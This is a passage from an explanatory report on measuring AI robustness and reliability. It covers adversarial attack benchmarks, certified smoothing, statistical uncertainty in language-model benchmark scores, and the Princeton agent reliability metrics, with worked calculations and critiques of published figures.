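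AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that isn't affected by rescaling the network's outputs. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth makes random changes without using information about the network's internal calculations. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. For one network, the attacks individually gave robust accuracies of 89.48%, 35.82%, 0% and 0%. The correct figure is therefore 0%, although the network's developers had reported 31.4%.

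Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that don't use randomness. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one network, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested with the limit of 8, the two highest reported scores fell from 68.7% to 36.45% and from 66.9% to 26.93%. Both ended up below the 44.04% scored by a 2018 network built with adversarial training, which means generating attacked pictures during training and teaching the network to label them correctly.

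### The RobustBench leaderboard

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a public leaderboard with a library of downloadable networks, and AutoAttack became its standard test. The best CIFAR-10 network listed there classifies 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly and has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, compared with 94.78% and 0.00% for an ordinary network.

The leaderboard excludes defences that rely on randomness or that hide the information PGD needs, because these often make attacks harder to run without making the classifier much more robust. It also accepts results from attacks designed for one particular network, in case developers have learned to beat AutoAttack specifically.

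Small differences in rank mean little. The runner-up scored 73.10%, which put it 61 pictures behind the leader in a test set of 10,000. Progress seems to have slowed. The newest of the 98 networks that *VanillaBench* (2026) took from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard dated from 2024. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites research in which robust accuracy rose with larger networks and more data but levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered pictures also fool people. No listed network is close to 90%, so that figure is presumably an extrapolation.

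The leaderboard is less useful for measuring how much accuracy a network loses when it is made robust. The best network is only 1.1 points less accurate on unaltered pictures than the ordinary one, but it is much larger. A fair comparison needs the same network with and without adversarial training, so *VanillaBench* looks for published results on matching designs.

A network that resists adversarial attacks may still classify images poorly in bad weather. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest level of artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained ones got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Averaged over all the types of image corruption, however, adversarial training does improve accuracy.

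A network that resists one kind of attack may not resist another. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a "multi-norm worst-case gap" averaging 23.5 percentage points across ten networks, where a norm is a way of measuring the size of a change to an image. The exact figure deserves some caution, because *Auto-ART* lists a robust accuracy of 64.58% for a network that RobustBench puts at 60.73%.

Anyone can repeat the leaderboard's tests with the RobustBench software, but a quick run is imprecise. In its tutorial, a network has a robust accuracy of 52% on 50 pictures against two of AutoAttack's four attacks. The standard 95% confidence interval for that result is about 38% to 66%, and the full test gives 59.53%. Another free library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which IBM started, covers a wider range of attacks and defences. It can also estimate the average size of the smallest change that fools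 a classifier, which is useful when nobody knows how much a real attacker would be willing to change a picture.

### Certified robustness by randomised smoothing

A formal method can prove that an image's classification will stay the same under every change below a given size, including changes that no existing attack would find. ISO/IEC's *Methodology for the use of formal methods* (2023), the second part of the series, covers techniques that produce a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Checking a network exactly takes a lot of computation, and in 2019 no exact method worked on networks large enough for ImageNet.

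*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier around an existing one. The new classifier makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, labels them all with the original network and returns the most common label. A small change to the picture has little effect on the label counts because the noise is much larger than the change.

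The theorem gives a radius within which no change can alter the result. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label and q is an upper bound on the probability of any other label, then

radius = (σ ÷ 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)]

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Setting q to 1 − p, the most cautious choice, simplifies the formula to σ × Φ⁻¹(p). With noise of 0.5 and p = 0.9,

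radius = 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64

Changing the picture shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case for any network that gives 90% of the original copies the same label. In that case, a change of size d reduces the share to Φ(1.28 − d ÷ 0.5), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and 0.5 is the standard deviation of the noise. After a change of size 0.3, at least 75% of the copies still get that label, and the share can't fall to 50% until d reaches 0.64.

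Size here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. On the 0 to 255 scale, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of about 163 in one colour value, 16 in each of a hundred values or 5 in each of a thousand. This is a small allowance for a large picture. A standard ImageNet input has about 150,000 colour values, and changing each by 4 out of 255, a common limit in attack tests, produces a change of size 6.1, which the certificate does not cover.

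Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, allowing a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 get the same label, the reasoning behind the rule of three shows only that p is at least 0.99993, so with noise of 0.5 the radius can't exceed about 1.9.

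On ImageNet with noise of 0.5, the smoothed classifier was right on 57% of unaltered pictures, and right with a certified radius of at least 1.0 on 37%. Less noise allowed higher accuracy but only smaller radii. Certifying one picture took 110 seconds, so the researchers tested a sample of 500. Predicting without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the classifier then declined to answer for 12% of pictures at the same 0.1% error allowance.

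The guarantee covers any change within the radius, however it was produced, but applies only to the smoothed classifier and the picture in question. It ensures that the label stays the same even if that label is wrong, as when the classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Rotating a picture slightly or shifting its colours can easily exceed the radius while leaving the object obvious to a person. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* cites an experiment in which changes of hue and saturation reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%.

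A certificate gives a lower limit on a network's worst-case accuracy, and an attack gives an upper limit. Croce and Hein's results include a network for handwritten digits with a lower limit of 93.32%, proven by a different formal method. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 93.96%, so its true worst-case accuracy lies between the two figures. The gap is usually much wider for ordinary photographs.

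### From test scores to failures in use

All these measures assume a fixed list of labels, but vision-language models answer questions about pictures in free text. If a model calls a vehicle a "truck" in the original picture and a "van" in the altered one, testers need a rule for deciding whether that is a failure. Image tests also leave out changes in how users word the question, which matter for AI agents too. Findings about the size of image classifiers may not carry over to vision-language models. Research cited in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* found that larger image classifiers tend to be more robust, but larger language models are not consistently so.

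Even for ordinary classifiers, test scores are only weakly linked to failures in use. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose corruptions that are common in camera images, but they didn't check whether networks with a lower mCE fail less often in use. Attack tests are further from everyday use, since most images given to a classifier haven't been manipulated by an attacker. They are more relevant where someone gains from a mistake, as with a filter for banned images.

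ISO/IEC's draft on statistical methods is more practical. It requires developers to describe where they intend to use the system and list the changes it is likely to meet there. They then test the system under these changes, separately and in meaningful combinations, and repeat the tests on data from actual use. A speech recogniser for Germany, for example, should cope with background noise and cheap microphones. Testing it on Austrian German would show how it performs outside its intended use.

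The draft counts a system as robust if its performance drops by less than a threshold that the developer set before the test. Setting the threshold in advance stops developers from choosing one that their system has already met. But the draft doesn't specify what the threshold should be, so two companies could measure the same eight-point drop and one could count its system as robust while the other could not. The same choice of threshold arises where the law requires robustness, as the EU AI Act does for high-risk systems.

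## NIST's study of how certain a benchmark score is

Evaluators need to know how much of a system's score is luck before they can say that it has met a threshold or beaten a rival. A language model may do well because the test happened to contain questions that suit it, or because it gave right answers that it would not give on another run. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) examined both kinds of luck in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST published in February as AI 800-3. They tested 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages). They also tried their methods on simulated results.

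### Accuracy on the test and on similar questions

Keller and colleagues distinguish two quantities that are often conflated in a single published score. Benchmark accuracy is a language model's accuracy on the exact questions in the test. Generalised accuracy is its accuracy on the whole population of similar questions, including those that nobody has written. A laboratory choosing a language model for its chemists needs to know the generalised accuracy, because the chemists won't ask the questions in GPQA-Diamond. Benchmark accuracy is enough when only the specific questions in the test matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test with a published list of questions.

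Generalised accuracy is more uncertain than benchmark accuracy because it has two sources of error. A language model's answers vary from run to run, even on the same question, and a different set of 198 questions might have been easier or harder. Only run-to-run variation affects benchmark accuracy, and testers can shrink the resulting error as far as they like by asking each question many times. Repeating the same questions doesn't reduce the error that comes from which questions were chosen.

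Suppose a language model gets 78% of 198 questions right, answering each once. The textbook standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, is

√(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 198) = 0.029

or 2.9 points. The 95% interval for similar questions extends about 6 points either way, from 72% to 84%. A rival that scored 75% could easily be just as good.

The quantity 0.78 × 0.22 is the variance of a single answer, and it splits into two parts. The between-question part measures how much the chance of a right answer differs from one question to another. The within-question part measures how unpredictable the answer to a given question is. With K answers to each of n questions, as Miller (2024) shows in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the standard error for similar questions is

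√( (between + within ÷ K) ÷ n )

For the same questions, the between-question part drops out. If 35% of the variance lies between questions and 65% within them, the standard errors for a score of 78% are:

| Answers to each question | Standard error, same 198 questions | Standard error, similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 points | 2.9 points |
| 4 | 1.2 points | 2.1 points |
| 100 | 0.2 points | 1.8 points |

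The textbook formula gives 2.9 points for both benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy, so it overstates the uncertainty about accuracy on the fixed test. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found that the textbook intervals for benchmark accuracy were much wider than the correct ones. The textbook intervals for generalised accuracy were valid, but averaging several runs per question gave narrower ones. Two language models can therefore differ by a statistically significant amount on the 198 questions even when there is no good evidence that either would do better on similar ones.

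### How the mixed model works

Keller and colleagues also estimated generalised accuracy with a generalised linear mixed model, a common method in other fields that few AI testers use. In the simplest version of such a model, each language model has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and

log-odds of a right answer = ability − difficulty

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). They are zero for an even chance, positive for anything better and negative for anything worse. They have no upper or lower limit, so subtracting a difficulty never produces an impossible probability. A language model with an ability of 2 would have these chances:

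| Difficulty of the question | Log-odds | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | 98% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% |

The method is "mixed" because it treats abilities as fixed effects and question difficulties as random effects. Each ability is a single unknown number to estimate. The tester treats the difficulties as draws from a bell curve, which represents the whole population of similar questions, and estimates the curve's width. Software then searches for the abilities and width that make the recorded right and wrong answers most probable.

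Generalised accuracy is the average chance of a right answer over the whole curve. If the difficulties have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, a language model with an ability of 2 has a generalised accuracy of about 78%. This is well below its 88% chance on a question of average difficulty, because a question one standard deviation harder lowers that chance by 38 points, while one that much easier raises it by only 10. By the same calculation, about 35% of the variance comes from differences between questions and 65% from unpredictable answers to the same question. The standard errors above use these shares.

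Keller and colleagues used this division to show how two tasks with similar scores can differ. On BIG-Bench Hard, a group of language models averaged about 83% both on "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and on "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid. Compared with Formal Fallacies, the models' results on a given penguin question varied less from run to run, but their performance varied more between questions. More runs would therefore help more in making the Formal Fallacies score precise, while new questions would help more with the penguin score.

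NIST estimated that GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were harder for the 22 language models than its physics and biology questions. The question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to these estimates. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for language models, or that the ratings may be inaccurate even for people.

### What could make the intervals wrong

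On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave the narrowest intervals for generalised accuracy, but it needs more assumptions than averaging. Testers can check some of these assumptions against the data. For instance, the simple version uses one number for a language model's ability. If a language model is strong in physics and weak in chemistry, its accuracy on a new set of questions depends on how many are about chemistry. Testers can estimate a separate ability for each subject, but they then have less data for each estimate.

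The simple version also doesn't account for guessing. It gives a language model with an ability of 2 a 2% chance on a question with a difficulty of 6, but a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. *Lost in Benchmarks* (2025) uses a fuller model with four properties for each question: its difficulty, how sharply it separates strong language models from weak ones, the chance of guessing the answer, and the highest chance that even a very strong language model has of getting it right.

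Related questions can cause much larger errors. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small language model on maths problems made from templates, with several variants of each. The score's standard deviation across samples of 100 problems was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they came from only ten templates. The textbook intervals were about equally wide in both cases, and with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time instead of 95%. Translations of one question are related in the same way, and on a set of maths problems in ten languages, Miller found that the correct standard error was 1.88 times the textbook one. A mixed model can account for this with an extra random effect for each template or original question, which matters for multilingual tests such as Global-MMLU Lite.

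Such mistakes seem to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical testing pipelines report standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small.

Textbook intervals also tend to be too narrow on small benchmarks. In simulations from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), textbook 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals or simple Bayesian ones instead.

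All these methods also treat the benchmark as a random sample from some population. GPQA Diamond contains only questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts did not. "Similar questions" therefore means questions that would pass the same filter, not graduate science questions in general.

### Comparing two language models on the same questions

Suppose language model A gets 154 of the 198 questions right (78%) and language model B gets 148 (75%). If a tester knows only the two scores, the standard error of A's 3-point lead is √(2.94² + 3.08²), or about 4.3 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

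That calculation treats the scores as if they came from different tests. When both language models answer the same questions, an easy set helps both of them, and only the questions on which they disagree can separate them. If A alone is right on a questions and B alone on b, A's lead is (a − b) ÷ n. For small leads, its standard error is about

√(a + b) ÷ n

| What the tester knows | Standard error of the lead | Approximate 95% interval |
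|---|---|---|
| Only the two scores | 4.3 points | −5 to +11 |
| 30 disagreements: A right on 18, B on 12 | 2.8 points | −2 to +8 |
| 10 disagreements: A right on 8, B on 2 | 1.6 points | 0 to +6 |

Pairing narrows the interval in both cases, but the lead is still doubtful. Even with only ten disagreements, an 8–2 split is weak evidence, because ten tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about 11% of the time.

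Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that, with one answer per question, the standard error of a paired lead is usually about the same as that of a single score. A language model scoring 78% on GPQA-Diamond would therefore need a lead of nearly 6 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Averaging repeated answers to each question often makes a much smaller lead significant, because pairing cancels much of the variation in difficulty and leaves mainly run-to-run variation, which averaging reduces. For a programming test with 164 questions and scores near 50%, Wang puts the smallest significant difference at 11 points for separate scores, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

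A real difference must be even larger for a tester to have a good chance of detecting it. Miller assumes 198 questions of widely varying difficulty and calculates that, for an 80% chance of a significant result, two language models must differ by 13.2 points with one answer per question or 7.5 points with ten. Both figures are slightly too high because Miller subtracts too little for the overlap between the models. The stated assumptions give 12.9 and 6.8 points.

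The leading language models' scores are much closer together than that. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists the top three scores in September as 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. First and third place are one and a half questions apart. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new releases because scores have reached its ceiling.

Paired comparisons require each language model's result on every question, which many leaderboards leave out. For testers who have these results, *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that makes paired comparisons and can also account for related questions.

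### NIST's draft guidance and the gaps in published results

In January 2026, NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, voluntary guidance on benchmarks that software runs and marks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides the process into three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the draft recommends that testers write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result, report confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid claims that go beyond the test. It also treats internet access as a risk, because a language model might look up the answers. Comments closed in March, but in July the best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, still linked to the draft.

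Researchers at Princeton University praised the draft's structure in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) but objected that it concentrates on accuracy and treats repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and precision. Two AI agents might each complete 70% of their tasks, with one failing on the same 30% every time and the other on a different 30% in each run. A company can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but it can't do this with the second because the failures change from run to run. Both agents have the same average accuracy, but dividing the variance between tasks and runs would show the difference. The researchers also want testers to reword instructions, ask agents how confident they are, and report how severe the failures were.

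Published results rarely include even the basic details. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 AI models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the records lacked at least one setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test. The temperature, which controls how much a language model's answers vary, was missing from 93.9%. In 180 cases where a developer and an outside tester had both reported results, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the outside testers' records contained an average of 16.6% of them.

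Some of these gaps may come from the collection rather than from the testers. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues looked for. But they had matching documentation cards for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median may reflect missing cards more than what the benchmarks' creators wrote. Settings that a developer published only in a technical report could also count as missing.

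Independent checks are also rare. 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark had a result from only one party. Among 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, 51.9% contained scores more than 5% apart. This threshold makes no allowance for chance. If two testers each ran the same language model once on the same 198 questions, with an accuracy of 78% and the variance shares used earlier, their scores would differ by more than five points about one time in seven. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain most of the disagreements, unless many of the benchmarks are very small. In one case of closer agreement, the research group Epoch AI measured 84.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on GPQA-Diamond, with a standard error of 2.6 points, while Google had reported 86.4%.

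### Leaked questions, wrong answer keys and the wrong test

A confidence interval covers only random error. It does not account for contamination, in which test questions or their answers get into a language model's training data and raise its score. More runs only give a more precise estimate of the inflated score. For example, if a model has memorised the answers to 20% of the questions and would get 70% of the others right, its expected score is 76% rather than 70%.

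OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends replacing SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, with a different benchmark because it is increasingly contaminated. OpenAI also audited the 27.6% of tasks that language models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that could reject correct solutions. The tasks with faulty tests make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer who wrote only correct code might score as low as 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which the faulty tests may partly explain.

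Expert-written questions have errors too. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a June update addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. Stanford AI Lab reports 88 flawed questions in GSM8K, and correcting them moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third lowest to second in the ranking. Wrong answer keys can also distort other metrics. The Princeton researchers found that errors in τ-bench, a customer-service test, made some agents look overconfident.

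Statistics can help find such questions. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) uses patterns in language models' answers to pick out suspicious questions for experts to check, and NIST suggests using difficulty estimates in a similar way. But someone still has to read the question and correct the answer key. Contamination is easier to prevent than to correct. NIST has launched a programme that tests AI models on data hidden from them beforehand, as described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

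A narrow interval also doesn't show that a benchmark has construct validity. Generalised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond measures only how well a language model answers multiple-choice science questions of the same kind. It is little evidence of whether the model can design an experiment or notice that a measurement is implausible. Expanding the benchmark to 10,000 questions would cut the standard error of a 78% score to 0.4 percentage points, but it would provide no new evidence about either skill.

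## Twelve reliability metrics for AI agents

An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, so it can fail in more ways than a language model answering a multiple-choice question. An agent that rebooks flights may handle the same request correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday, stop when a database is slow to respond, or refund the wrong customer. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these failures.

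In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models as agents on four aspects of reliability, adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with faults, changed data formats and reworded requests. Predictability is whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail. Safety is how often and how badly it breaks the rules it was given. They concluded that two years of large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability.

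They use "reliability" more loosely than engineers and NIST do. They argue that nobody can apply the usual definition to agents yet, because there is no agreement on what counts as a failure or what range of tasks and conditions to cover. Under their substitute definition, even an agent that fails every time gets a perfect score for consistency.

### Repeated runs of the same task

If an agent has a probability p of completing a task, and its runs are independent, two common measures describe what happens over k runs:

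pass^k = pᵏ (it succeeds every time)

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ (it succeeds at least once)

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time passes five runs in a row only 59% of the time, but passes at least one of the five 99.999% of the time. The second measure suits jobs where someone can check several attempts and keep the best, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. The first is better for customer service, where each customer gets one attempt and every attempt needs to go well.

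Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency with a different formula. If p is now the share of runs in which the agent completed a particular task, its score on that task is

(2p − 1)²

and the agent's overall score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, the possible scores are:

| Successes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1 |

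The formula separates an agent that fails the same tasks every time from one whose failures change from run to run, even if their accuracy is the same. Here are two that both succeed 90% of the time:

| Agent | pass^5 | pass@5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of success on every task | 59% | 99.999% | 0.64 |
| Always succeeds on nine tasks in ten, always fails on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 1 |

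### How the metrics work

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks |
| | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference between runs in how often they use each type of action |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average edit distance between runs |
| | Resources | exp(−average relative variation in cost, time and other resources) |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail ÷ normal accuracy |
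| | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats ÷ normal accuracy |
| | Prompts | Accuracy with reworded requests ÷ normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − expected calibration error |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a random success had higher stated confidence than a random failure |
| | Brier | 1 − Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity where the agent broke a rule |

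All twelve metrics range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The robustness ratios are capped at 1, even if the agent does better under the changed conditions.

The edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into another, divided by the length of the longer sequence. Suppose an agent searches, opens a file, calculates and answers in one run, and in the next it searches, calculates, opens the file and answers. Both runs have the same mix of actions, so the score for the mix is 1. Turning one four-action sequence into the other takes two substitutions, so the score for order is 0.5.

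The overall score is

reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) ÷ 3

Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 0.839 for consistency, 0.844 for predictability and 0.973 for robustness on a customer-service test, an average of 0.89. The consistency score weights outcomes, actions and resources equally, and the predictability score uses only the Brier metric.

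Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of this average because severe failures are rare, and good scores elsewhere would hide them. They report it separately as

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a broken rule × average severity)

where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. Keeping safety separate is sensible, but the formula is still an average and can hide the same thing. An agent that does something catastrophic on 1% of tasks scores 0.99. So does an agent that commits a minor violation on 4% of them.

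### GAIA, τ-bench and the test procedure

The researchers ran every model on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. They used 165 GAIA questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code. Each question has one short answer that a program can check, and people usually answer more than 90% of GAIA questions correctly. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database, and it passes if the database ends up in the correct state.

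The airline test has 50 tasks, but earlier research found faults in 24 of them, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. The faults listed in Princeton University's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* include wrong passenger details, tasks set on dates that had passed, and answer keys that required an agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy. According to Princeton University's *Provider: Google*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8% on all 50 tasks and 71.8% on the 26 without known faults. Its calibration score was also lower on the full set, at 0.56 compared with 0.77, because wrong answer keys make a correct agent look overconfident.

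The paper describes five runs of each task under identical conditions, followed by runs with deliberate changes:

- GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reworded each request five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- The test software made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%, mostly through timeouts and server errors.
- It also renamed data fields and changed formats, for instance from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM".

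After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then read the record of the run and judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

The results are public on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* website. The researchers added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 after their first draft, but had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8. The newest model covered came out in May 2026, so the results don't directly measure the reliability of the leading models at the end of the year.

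### What the tests found

Outcome consistency, averaged over the two benchmarks, ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. Agents usually choose similar actions from run to run but perform them in a different order. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for its mix of actions and 0.53 for their order. Its resource score of 0.61 implies that cost, time and similar quantities typically varied by about half their average between runs of the same task, which would make the agent hard to budget for.

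Smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a problem in more ways. Another reason is that an agent counts as consistent if it fails the same task every time. In Princeton University's *Benchmark: GAIA*, the least accurate agent got 12.9% of questions right and the most accurate got 79.2%, yet both scored 0.84 for outcome consistency.

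Rewording requests lowered robustness scores more than technical faults did. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 with injected faults and all scored at least 0.91 with changed formats, while scores with reworded requests ranged from 0.66 to 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.69 with reworded requests, meaning its accuracy fell from 46.7% to about 32%. It scored higher on τ-bench, at 0.83. Rabanser and colleagues think misreading a request does less harm there because an airline agent has few possible actions, whereas an agent searching the web can search for entirely the wrong thing. Some of the drop may also come from rewordings that lost information. The researchers told GPT-4o to preserve the information when it reworded requests, but they don't describe any human check that it did.

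The high scores for faults deserve less weight. In the code printed in the paper's appendix, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time. If the software ran as printed, only about 2% of tool calls returned an error to the agent, not 20%, and an agent making 20 calls per task would see no errors in about two-thirds of its tasks.

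Calibration has improved a good deal in newer models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination, which a company needs to decide which results a person should check, has not improved as steadily. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the calibration score on GAIA rose from 0.63 to 0.79, but discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. The newer model is better at estimating how often it succeeds overall but worse at telling which answers are wrong. If it had stated 79% confidence every time, its Brier metric would have been about 0.84 instead of 0.80.

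Newer models also break fewer rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke at least one rule in 12% of τ-bench cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 6%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models.

The severity figures are harder to trust. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate, but GPT-5.5's harm score of 0.40 on τ-bench means an average severity of 0.6, which is above "medium". The labels are also lenient. GPT-4o is told to score high-severity violations, such as exposed personal data, from 6 to 8 on a ten-point scale, but the metric counts those scores as medium. The researchers had not validated GPT-4o's judgments against human ones and list this as future work.

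### Whether reliability really lags behind accuracy

A 20-point rise in accuracy and a 0.08 rise in a reliability score are not directly comparable, but one way to compare them is by the share of the remaining gap to a perfect score that each newer model closed. The GPT-5.2 figures come from Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and the reductions in the gap are rounded to the nearest 5%.

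| Models compared | Benchmark | Accuracy | Reduction in errors | Reliability | Reduction in gap to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 60.3% → 79.5% | 50% | 0.81 → 0.89 | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 59.0% → 80.8% | 55% | 0.72 → 0.86 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% → 82.1% | 35% | 0.81 → 0.86 | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 46.7% → 79.2% | 60% | 0.74 → 0.84 | 40% |
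| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% → 76.2% | 50% | 0.78 → 0.82 | 20% |

Reliability lags in every row, modestly on τ-bench and more clearly on GAIA. Princeton University also found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

Some of the lag comes from how the researchers define consistency. GPT-5.5's outcome consistency on τ-bench is 0.83, barely above GPT-5.2's 0.80. The published figures fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks, not the five described in the paper, because a success rate of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs but no whole number of successes in 130. With three runs, a task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0.11 if its results are mixed. GPT-5.5 must therefore have had mixed results on five tasks, and GPT-5.2 on six. The totals imply that GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on 18 or 19 tasks, and GPT-5.2 on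 12 or 13. An airline would probably call that a large gain in reliability. Outcome consistency hardly changed because most of the gain came from having fewer tasks that always failed and more that always succeeded, and both kinds score 1.

The Brier metric has the opposite bias, since it rises with accuracy. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so its score can improve even if it gets no better at predicting its own failures. The claim that all the metrics are independent of accuracy is therefore too strong. Predictability accounted for nearly two-thirds of GPT-5.5's gain in overall reliability over GPT-5.2.

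The small number of tasks also makes the estimates imprecise. A standard 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's outcome consistency on τ-bench runs from about 0.69 to 0.96, so the improvement over GPT-5.2 could be small, fairly large, or zero.

Rabanser and colleagues also corrected the consistency formula after four readers independently spotted a mistake. The original formula divided one estimate of the variation between runs by another that was always smaller when the runs disagreed. Any task with both successes and failures therefore got a negative score, which the software raised to zero. Four successes in five runs scored 0 instead of 0.36, so the metric only measured the share of tasks on which every run agreed. In *New Paper*, an essay on the first draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. That range predates the correction and shouldn't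 be compared with current scores.

The new formula is an improvement, but it gives agents scores that are too high when there are few runs, because the outcomes of a few runs can match by chance. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but it would average 0.20 with five runs and 0.33 with three.

The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, which reduces variation between runs. They couldn't do this for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so they left those at their default settings. The difference in settings may have made some newer models look less consistent than older ones tested at zero.

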